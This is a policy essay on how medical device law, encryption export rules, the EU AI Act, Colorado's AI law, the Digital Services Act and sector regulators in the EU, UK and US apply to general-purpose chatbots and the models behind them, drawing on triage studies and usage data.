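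A chatbot that interviews patients and lists likely diagnoses is very hard to describe as anything but a medical device. Google ran its version as an experiment, with participants' informed consent. A company that wants to stay outside device law has a reason to let users lead the conversation, even though that seems to give worse results.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, sex and whether friends had played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

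The 52% figure comes from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product made no such errors in another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other well-known emergencies.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test resembled an exam, because it made the product choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. They gave six other models the basic versions of the same cases. On the emergencies, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses in the original format and 50% when they could answer freely. But all the free answers that fell short recommended care the same day, which the scale counted as care within 24 to 48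 hours. In a separate test on an asthma case, GPT-5.2 picked the right letter in 4 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free answers.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in ordinary use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so they haven't shown that it is safe either. Their criticism also leaves another original finding largely intact. When a patient described suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses if the message contained no test results. It displayed the banner in none of 16 if the message included normal test results, even though the danger to the patient was the same.

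A chatbot can avoid missing emergencies by treating too many cases as urgent. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that GPT-4o recognised all 28 emergencies but gave the right level of urgency in only 42% of 112 cases, because it tended to rate non-emergencies as more urgent than they were. The maker of a medical device has to justify to a regulator how many needless hospital visits it will accept to prevent one missed emergency, while the maker of a product with no stated medical purpose can decide this by itself.

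### Triage and crisis chatbots under the EU's draft guidelines

Under the AI Act, a system can also be high-risk without being a medical device, because Annex III lists systems intended to evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the European Commission includes a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department even if it makes no clinical assessment. The law firm thinks a mental health crisis chatbot that assesses urgency and directs the response could also be covered. The Commission excludes software for managing appointments, identifying patients or transcribing emergency calls.

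If a triage tool is also a medical device, its maker must comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. The AI Act's high-risk rules would apparently apply to such a tool from December 2027, the earlier of the Omnibus's two dates. Unlike machinery, medical devices stayed under the AI Act's direct requirements, though in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them out too, as part of a separate revision of device law.

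A general chatbot might also be a high-risk triage system without being a medical device. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, emergency triage could count as an intended purpose of a chatbot advertised for any task, with no uses excluded. Device law has no such presumption, and the MDR's recital treats general-purpose software as not a medical device.

### The argument that chatbots already need approval

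Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation at TU Dresden, and colleagues argued in 2023 that chatbots giving medical advice need approval as medical devices. In MEDICA, Gilbert called them "unsafe tools when it comes to medical advice", because nobody could be certain of the quality or consistency of their answers. *A future role for health applications of large language models* then called on regulators to enforce safety standards. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) applied the argument to chatbots that act like therapists, citing documented harms, including suicides.

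The argument is strongest for chatbots whose makers claim a medical role. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* considers it likely illegal to offer patients in the EU a chatbot that claims to give medical advice without complying with the device rules. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots, none of them approved in the EU, the US or Australia by September 2024. Yet 59% presented themselves as medical experts, some with titles such as "Doctor" or "Nurse". A regulator could act against many of these under existing law.

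The argument is harder to apply to a general chatbot whose maker disclaims medical use. The Petrie-Flom essay argues that OpenAI's failure to build in safeguards against diagnosis is a design choice and therefore evidence of what the company intends. This goes too far, because the same reasoning would make a search engine a medical device. OpenAI's statement about recommending how urgently to see a clinician is better evidence of intent, at least for ChatGPT Health. In the EU, the argument is weaker still for ordinary chatbots, which Marsfeldt and colleagues give as an example of software with no intended medical purpose.

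A narrower product can get approval. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the decision-support tool Prof Valmed became the first language model product to get EU approval as a Class IIb device, in 2025. It uses an OpenAI model to search a curated database of guidelines and published research. OpenAI's models can thus be part of both an approved medical device and an unregulated chatbot.

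A general chatbot would have more trouble meeting medical device requirements, partly because its maker keeps changing it. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that EU and UK device rules require makers to assess and validate changes in a structured way. The FDA can approve some future updates in advance, but only within set bounds. A maker that updates one model for every purpose would have to check whether a change that improves the model's coding also affects its advice on chest pain.

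### What regulation would cost

The main worry about requiring approval is that people would lose access to useful information. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a fifth of those who had used AI for health gave the cost or difficulty of getting care as a major reason, and the share was higher among young people and people with low incomes. If makers had to get approval for every medical topic, they might train their chatbots to refuse health questions. Refusals could be dangerous in an emergency, since Weissman and colleagues found that much of the models' emergency advice, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, was suitable for bystanders.

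How much people would lose without health advice from chatbots depends on what they would use instead. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group did at least as well as the participants who used a chatbot, so the chatbot users would have lost little without it. The Google study suggests people could lose more as chatbots improve. But it tested a chatbot designed to interview patients, the kind of product device regulators are best equipped to assess.

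Enforcement is also difficult. A regulator can order a company to change its chatbot, but it can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. It also can't easily say at which message a conversation stops being information and becomes advice. These are good reasons not to require approval for every chatbot that can discuss an illness, but weaker reasons to exempt a product with "Health" in its name that invites people to upload their medical records, since a regulator can easily find such a product and its maker.

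Weissman suggests approving some models for general decision support without tying approval to particular diseases. He thinks this would probably be easier than confining a model to one medical use, but says nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues would at least have makers show that their products handle emergencies safely before releasing them widely. That seems a sensible place to start, because a test of emergencies can be demanding without covering all of medicine.

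### What regulators have done

The FDA has mostly moved towards lighter regulation. In January it issued guidance on decision support and wellness products without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. He also said the FDA was developing a new framework for AI (Nixon Peabody, 2026).

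The guidance did not exempt chatbots that advise patients, but in practice the FDA has not treated general chatbots as devices. Chris Robertson, a professor of law and public health at Boston University, told Law360 that this gives companies "carte blanche" to avoid their legal duties. The agency has paid more attention to products made for therapy. In November 2025 its advisers met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI.

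European regulators have not required approval for the leading chatbots either. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini lack the CE mark that would show they meet EU requirements for medical devices. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but people there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions. In the UK, the MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

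## Exemptions for mass-market and military customers

Companies that make general chatbots stay outside medical device law mainly by disclaiming a medical purpose. Other exemptions depend on who the customer is. Lawmakers have relaxed some rules for products that anyone can buy and for individuals who use AI at home. They have also exempted armed forces, because governments don't want product safety law to apply to defence. One general-purpose model can have all of these customers at once.

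### Encryption sold to the public

American export law contains the clearest mass-market exemption. Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments long restricted its export because hostile armies can use it as easily as banks can. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the US relaxed its rules in steps during the late 1990s, first for weaker products and for favoured buyers such as financial institutions. In January 2000, the US let companies sell widely available "retail" encryption to any customer, including foreign governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000).

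In 2002, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, opened mass-market treatment to encryption products with keys of any length in *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations*. The old limit was 64 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. After a 30-day review, a company could sell its product to anyone outside the embargoed countries, except sanctioned people and organisations, and didn't have to report its sales.

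Under the current test, products qualify as mass-market "based on the way they are sold", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Mass market (Section 740.17)*. Officials consider sales volume, price, the skill a user needs, the sales channels, the typical customer and whether the supplier turns buyers away. Products sold only to businesses can qualify, but network infrastructure and digital forensics tools can't. Makers can classify many products themselves and send in a yearly report. If a maker then offers a properly classified app to the public for free, the export rules no longer apply to it, according to the Bureau.

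In 2002 the agency argued that the change would protect national security without making it harder for American companies to compete. It also expected the change to help online commerce, privacy and the protection of critical infrastructure. Competition seems to have mattered a lot. WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* reported that William Reinsch, the official in charge, had promised to loosen the controls as far as American companies needed to stay competitive. There is also a practical reason to loosen them, since a licence does little to keep a product from a hostile buyer if anyone can get it in a shop.

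The exemption depends on a product's typical customer, so it still applies when an unusual customer buys the product. A foreign power company can protect its control-room laptops with the same software that students use, and the maker needs no extra permission. This fits the aim of making infrastructure safer. But the exemption concerns only exports, so it isn't evidence that the software is reliable, and it doesn't relieve the power company of any duty to protect its network.

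This exemption would be hard to copy for AI. Encryption software does the same job for a student as for a power company, while a general-purpose model does many different jobs. The test also depends on how widely a company sells a product, not on what the product can do. A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to for a small monthly fee would probably pass, so the exemption could cover the most capable models on the market. The export rules limit this problem by excluding network infrastructure, however widely it sells. That works because a telephone company's switching equipment is a different product from a home router, but a recipe app and a control-room tool may run on the same model.

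### Private users under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two flats to rent doesn't have to monitor the chatbot or keep its logs. This seems right, since few people could carry out such duties and no authority should check on them at home. The exemption doesn't cover the chatbot's provider, which has the same duties whether its customer is a student or a bank.

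The exemption depends on the activity, not the type of account. A recruiter who uses her own cheap consumer subscription to rank applicants for her employer is still using it for work. People use consumer accounts for sensitive work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks on its consumer plans.

Households can be harder to classify. A couple who ask a chatbot to rank applicants for a job as their nanny are acting as private people, but they are also about to become employers. The word "purely" in the exemption for personal use counts against them, though an authority seems unlikely to ask them for six months of logs. An applicant who doesn't get the job may be just as badly off as someone rejected by a company's software.

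### Colorado's exemption for chatbots

Colorado has tried to exempt the chatbot itself. The state passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026, and it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

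Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions about a person's access to jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services. A company that uses such technology must tell people about it. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what part the technology played, and it must offer human review on request where commercially reasonable.

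The law excludes technology that answers people's questions in ordinary language if it meets two conditions. It must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in these decisions, and it must have an acceptable-use policy that prohibits using its output in them. The law firm ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to qualify for this exclusion.

Some providers may have to rewrite their policies first. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic policies from 2024 and 2025 mostly allow consequential uses if a person checks the result, but Colorado requires a ban. Still, a provider that keeps the milder wording risks little. Developers owe customers documentation only for uses that the developers marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for. In a discrimination case, a developer is liable under the Colorado law only if the customer used the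 technology as the developer had intended, advertised or agreed. BSA wants a similar division of responsibility in Europe.

The law is less clear about an employer who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot whose terms forbid it. The exemption fails if "a person" intended the chatbot for such decisions, but the law doesn't specify whose intention counts. If the employer's does, he has to notify the applicants and explain rejections. If only the provider's does, the ban keeps the chatbot exempt, and the employer who ignored it doesn't have to notify applicants. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted this result. Another provision also supports the reading that favours applicants, because it preserves the liability of companies that use covered technology in ways its developer never intended. The attorney general could settle the question with a rule.

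*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions, and that individuals can't sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is unlikely to fund a search for employers who misuse chatbots, though job applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law.

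### Large audiences as a reason for more duties

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines, and applies stricter rules to those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot designated under the DSA (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

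"Search engine" is an awkward label for ChatGPT, which also writes poems and code. The European Commission calls it a hybrid service that can answer questions itself or search the internet first, according to TechCentral.ie's *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the designation could have far-reaching effects on AI products and the EU's own rules, but they expect many questions to stay open until the Commission begins supervising.

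OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. It must assess and reduce systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. CyberInsider also lists risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. The Commission could therefore ask how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal user without first deciding whether ChatGPT is a medical device.

The case for counting users is that even a rare fault can harm many people if a product is widely used. If a fault harmed one user in 100,000 each month, it would harm about 1,590 people a month on a service with 159 million users, and probably nobody on an app with 10,000. This is consistent with the encryption exemption, because wide sales make it pointless to license each buyer but don't make a product's faults less harmful. The AI Act follows the same reasoning when it includes the number of users among the criteria for designating a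 model as a systemic risk.

User numbers are easy to check but are a poor measure of what is at stake for each user. A translation tool for transport control rooms might have 30 customers and will never come near the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. The DSA designation also covers the ChatGPT service but not the underlying model, so it doesn't extend to a hiring tool that uses the same model through OpenAI's API.

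### What people use chatbots for

Studies of real conversations show that calling a chatbot a "consumer product" reveals little about how people use it. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT, mostly for practical guidance, writing and finding information. Making or analysing images and other media is the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* describes an earlier OpenAI study of more than a million chats. It found that work and personal uses were about equal in June 2024, but a year later 73% of conversations were unrelated to work.

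Anthropic counts coursework separately from personal use. In its *Economic Index March 2026 report*, the personal share of Claude conversations rose while the coursework share fell, partly because some students were on holiday. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* found that personal use also varies by day of the week.

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories, so they didn't have to rely on a company's summary. The histories contained 202,590 conversations. The participants do paid online tasks, and two-thirds were men, so the results don't represent the four countries.

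| Study | Period | Personal | Coursework | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | June 2025 | 73%, including coursework | Not separate | 27% |
| Anthropic, Claude | November 2025 | 35% | 19% | About 46% |
| Anthropic, Claude | February 2026 | 42% | 12% | About 46% |
| Anthropic, Claude | Spring 2026 | About 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends | Not given by day | Not given by day |
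| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, ChatGPT | December 2022 to February 2026 | 55–64%, depending on country | About as common as work | About as common as coursework |

People use the same product for routine and consequential requests. Claude users ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. At weekends, they use it less for business letters and slides and more for emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Just before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The type of task doesn't show whether a use is private or professional either. Of the conversations that produced a translation, 42% were for work and 44% were personal, so a provider can't assume that a translation request is for personal use.

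The same mix of uses includes health questions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found 15,555 health conversations in donated ChatGPT histories.

People also change what they use a chatbot for. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that within six months of signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. Someone who subscribes for help with cooking may be using the chatbot to assess her staff by the following year, so if a law classified customers when they signed up, those classifications would soon be out of date.

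None of these studies counts high-risk uses as the AI Act defines them. "Work" includes both correcting an email and choosing whom to dismiss, and "personal" includes both writing a poem and deciding what to do about chest pain. OpenAI's recent figures also leave out business accounts. The studies are good evidence that one product has very different uses, but they can't show how many of those uses should concern regulators.

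### The AI Act's military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems to the extent that companies sell them, or people use them, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, this exclusion applies whether a public body or a private contractor carries out the activity. It also covers a system that has not been placed on the EU market if its output is used in the EU exclusively for these purposes.

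Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the Act's reasons for the military exemption. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and defence is subject to international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework". These reasons concern who should make the rules and don't imply that military AI is safe.

It can be hard to tell which activities the exclusion covers. ECNL (2022), a European civil society organisation, asked during the negotiations whether "military purposes" would include peacekeeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* notes that national security is difficult to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. An intelligence service and a police force might use the same software to look for a terrorist suspect in a crowd.

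Other laws may still apply. According to another article on Verfassungsblog, EU data protection law exempts national security work only when purely governmental authorities carry it out. A company that analyses personal data for an intelligence service could therefore be outside the AI Act but still have to follow data protection law.

### One model with civilian and military customers

Under Recital 24, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls within the Act, and its provider must comply. Military users may still use the system for defence, and the Act doesn't govern that use. Anyone who uses a military system for a civilian or policing purpose, even temporarily, must make sure that the system complies with the Act.

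| Example | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| An army plans an exercise with a popular chatbot | The army's use is outside the Act, but the chatbot is still within it |
| A company sells one video-analysis system to an army and to city councils | The system is within the Act, and the company must comply |
| Police borrow an army's system to watch a football crowd | The police use is within the Act, and the police must ensure compliance |
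| A defence ministry ranks applicants for civilian office jobs | Probably within the Act, as a high-risk use |

Whether the Act covers the ministry's hiring tool is a matter of interpretation. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* reads the Act as covering it. Modulos sells compliance software and gains from a broad reading, but the reading is sensible because choosing an accountant is not a military activity, even if the accountant will work for a ministry of defence.

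The military exclusion in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models. A laboratory that sells the same model to the public and to an army therefore keeps its duties as a model provider, and Modulos agrees. A model trained solely for one country's armed forces would be a harder case, because Article 2(3) also protects the member states' powers over national security. The AI Office would probably struggle to demand that model's documentation.

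The rules on mixed use are clear enough but hard to apply. An authority can't easily check that a use is exclusively military when the details are secret. A police force that borrows the army's system has to make it comply but may not be allowed to see how it works, so buying a civilian product would often be simpler.

The military exclusion can also leave people with less protection where a mistake would be worse. If a model drops the word "not" from a warning to a bus driver, the AI Act's high-risk rules may require someone to have checked for that fault. The Act's rules on systems don't apply when the model makes the same mistake in a warning to a soldier, so any limits come from national and international law, or from contracts such as the one that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed.

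### Whether customer categories can survive a shared model

Supporters of use-based law can answer that these categories still work if the law classifies customers by what they are doing in each case. The words "in so far" in the military exclusion have this effect, and so does the AI Act's exemption for purely personal activities. The same person can then be exempt when she uses a model for personal purposes and a deployer when she uses it for work. But it is difficult to find out what a customer is doing, since people use chatbots in private and armies use them in secret.

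People who want to regulate the model would apply the same rules regardless of who its customers are. They can point out that exempting a laboratory because some of its customers are soldiers or hobbyists would deprive everybody else of the protection its tests provide. But testing the model doesn't settle what duties the police have to a football crowd when they use the model, so this approach still needs rules on use.

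Those who focus on suppliers would add up each supplier's customers instead of sorting them into categories. The EU's Digital Services Act shows that regulators can do this with a simple threshold. But a threshold based on public user numbers would miss a supplier with a few vital customers. Defence ministries also may not reveal how much they depend on an AI laboratory.

On balance, a customer's status is a good reason to exempt that customer, but not to exempt a product that others also use. Encryption could be an exception because it does the same job for everyone and the exemption removes only an export restriction. Colorado's law is riskier because it exempts a chatbot based on its marketing and terms. It then relies on an ambiguous phrase, "by a person", to cover an employer who ignores those terms.

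## Which regulator answers for a model used in every sector

An exemption that depends on how a customer uses a model works only if some authority checks that use. Most countries divide such checks by sector, with one regulator for medical devices, another for banks, and another for discrimination at work. A fault in a general-purpose model can appear in all of these sectors, although the model itself doesn't belong to any of them.

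### The UK's reliance on existing regulators

In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government asked existing regulators to apply five common principles to AI in their own fields. The principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Under this approach, each regulator works from laws it already enforces. The Financial Conduct Authority considers whether a bank's credit tool is fair, and the data protection regulator considers how a hiring tool uses personal data.

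In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the government acknowledged that general-purpose systems don't fit neatly into any one regulator's remit and that some risks might therefore go unaddressed. Labour promised a law on the most powerful models when it came to power later that year, but there still isn't one.

Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson who said in September that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be enough. In October, ministers were struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

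In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the UK's approach. They include the lack of a legal right to inspect models, of independent checks on developers' safety claims, of compulsory incident reporting and of a power to stop a dangerous model. Most of these gaps concern the developer, so they would remain even if the equality, health and financial regulators all did their own jobs perfectly.

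The government nevertheless hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to establish common international standards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). According to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026), the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 7 December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models.

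The research on delayed releases that Smith cites only modestly supports this worry, since the gap between the EU, which has an AI law, and the UK, which doesn't, was four percentage points. Ministers are also willing to act alone in one field, since their amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world.

### American agencies and the December 2026 bills

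The US has no general AI regulator. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) handles discrimination in hiring, the FDA handles medical devices, and several agencies supervise lending. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, so it is the federal agency most likely to investigate a general chatbot.

An agency's priorities can matter as much as its legal authority. In 2025, after a presidential order, the EEOC stopped pursuing cases based on disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group. Biased hiring software typically causes this kind of discrimination. Applicants can still sue, but no other federal agency took over the EEOC's role.

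The federal government long relied on "voluntary commitments and agency guidance" for the models themselves, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill it describes, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have required developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing. By September 2026, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

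Three newer proposals would instead create a regulator in the Commerce Department. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), under each proposal the regulator would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |
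| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding standards, make developers liable for some harms and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with backers from both parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

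A new regulator also needs a secure legal basis. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticised an earlier version of that bill because the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed the official in charge. The president appoints the department's other under secretaries, and the Senate confirms them.

All three proposals are about advanced models. The new regulator could find out why a model drops the word "not", but the EEOC would apparently still be responsible for a hiring tool built on that model, and the FDA for a medical device. The agencies would then need a way to share what they learned, a problem the EU has been trying to solve.

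### The EU's division of work after the Omnibus

The EU divides enforcement of the AI Act between the European Commission and the member states. *Article 88* of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, supervise most AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, calls this a "hybrid enforcement model".

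In the Omnibus, the European Union made the AI Office the sole supervisor of two groups of systems under the Act. In one group, the system's provider or another company in its corporate group also made the underlying general-purpose model. The original Act mentioned only systems and models from the same provider, so a company could perhaps have avoided the AI Office by putting its model and chatbot in separate subsidiaries.

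That group has several exceptions, because other authorities already specialise in the fields concerned. National authorities remain responsible for systems related to products under the safety laws in Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure, and systems for the administration of justice. They also remain responsible for certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

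The other group is AI that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, regardless of who made the model. The exceptions don't apply to this group either, at least on a literal reading. If LinkedIn, which the EU has designated as a very large platform, built another company's applicant-ranking tool into its service, the AI Office would supervise the tool.

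The European Union gives reach and consistency as its reasons. The Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act against these platforms, so it can consider a platform's risk assessments under both laws together.

### One model in four products

Suppose a laboratory's model is used in the laboratory's own chatbot, another firm's hiring tool, a credit tool a bank built for its own use, and a medical device.

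The AI Office supervises the laboratory as provider of the chatbot. But its exclusive role covers deployers only if they belong to the provider's corporate group, so a national authority supervises an employer outside that group who uses the chatbot to rank CVs.

A national authority also supervises the hiring tool, because the software firm is independent of the laboratory. The AI Office would supervise a nearly identical tool sold by the laboratory. It would also take over supervision of the firm's tool if the laboratory bought the firm, although the risks to applicants would not change.

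The national authority that supervises the bank's finances normally also supervises its credit tool. *Article 74* lets a member state choose another authority if the two coordinate. If the laboratory sells the bank a finished credit tool, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory and the national authority would supervise only the bank, because the exception covers systems "provided by" financial institutions. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, instead describes the exception as covering systems "used by" these institutions, but the official text doesn't support that reading.

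The national device authority is responsible for the medical device whether or not the laboratory makes it, because medical devices are Annex I products.

| | EU, under the AI Act | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own chatbot | AI Office | Several, including the data protection and online safety regulators | Mainly the FTC |
| Another firm's hiring tool | National market surveillance authority | Equality and data protection regulators | EEOC |
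| Bank's own credit tool | National financial supervisor, unless the state chooses another authority | Financial Conduct Authority | Consumer finance and banking regulators |
| Medical device | National device authority | MHRA | FDA |
| The model itself | AI Office | No regulator with a general right to inspect it | No dedicated regulator in law |

The EU's arrangement has a clear advantage over the other two because it makes somebody responsible for the model. It also spares a large laboratory from having up to 27 national authorities examine the same chatbot. The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, make its promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. With a yearly turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day. The office can also recover the cost of its work on proven violations,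 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### When supervisors disagree

Two authorities can reach different conclusions about the same model and both be right. A model that misreads one message in 200 may be accurate enough to sort job applications by postcode but far too unreliable to translate safety warnings. The Act allows for this by tying the accuracy a system needs to its intended purpose.

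Other disagreements would be harmful. Suppose an employer uses the laboratory's chatbot to rank applicants. The AI Office might decide that hiring was never one of the chatbot's intended purposes, so the laboratory doesn't have the high-risk duties for it. The national authority might decide that hiring was an intended purpose, so the employer hasn't changed the purpose and is only a deployer. Together, these decisions would leave nobody with a provider's duties.

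Article 75 of the European Union's AI Act makes this less likely. If national authorities suspect that a general-purpose system with a possible high-risk use breaks the rules, they must evaluate it with the AI Office and inform the other authorities. But the article doesn't specify whose view prevails if they disagree about the employer.

Banks may meet the problem sooner. The European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, warned about it in an opinion on the Omnibus. A bank may use one model to calculate how much capital it needs and another to decide who gets a loan. The AI Act treats only the second as high-risk, but banking law expects the capital model to play an essential part in lending decisions too. One supervisor checks the capital model and another checks the lending model, usually at different times, and they may give "different and potentially conflicting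 guidance". For example, the banking supervisor might want the bank to keep using certain data because it predicts defaults well, while the other authority objects that it disadvantages one ethnic group.

The two supervisors also can't exchange information freely. National authorities are supposed to report relevant findings to the ECB, but the ECB considers it has no legal basis to send them its own confidential findings. National authorities may therefore have to repeat investigations the ECB has already done. The ECB asked for an amendment to Article 74 to fix this, but the final Omnibus left the article unchanged. The ECB also acknowledged that sharing information wouldn't completely resolve a conflict between the two sets of requirements.

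### What a sector authority can find out about the model

A national authority that investigates a hiring tool can demand the software firm's documentation and, under certain conditions, its source code. But a firm that uses the model through an API has no copy of the weights to hand over. The authority can still learn a lot by testing the finished product. Without knowing anything about the model's training, it could send the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores.

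Testing the product may reveal a fault but not its source. If the national authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, and it has made every appropriate effort to get that information, it can ask the AI Office for it. The AI Office must reply within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant. The Commission can examine a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and the European Union has since set out this power in more detailed rules. The national authority can ask the Commission to examine a model but can't examine it under this power itself.

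This seems a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but it makes every national investigation of a model's faults depend on the AI Office, which may misjudge which information is relevant when it doesn't know the sector. An official who has never worked on medical devices might not realise that a model's trouble with decimal points could lead to a tenfold overdose.

The software firm can also complain to the AI Office if the laboratory withholds the information it owes. The Commission has set up separate complaints channels for such firms, the public and whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office could learn through these channels that a hiring tool and a medical device have the same fault, even if neither national authority suspects it.

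### The AI Office's staff and early record

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. The AI Office also planned to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and a testing programme for companies, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

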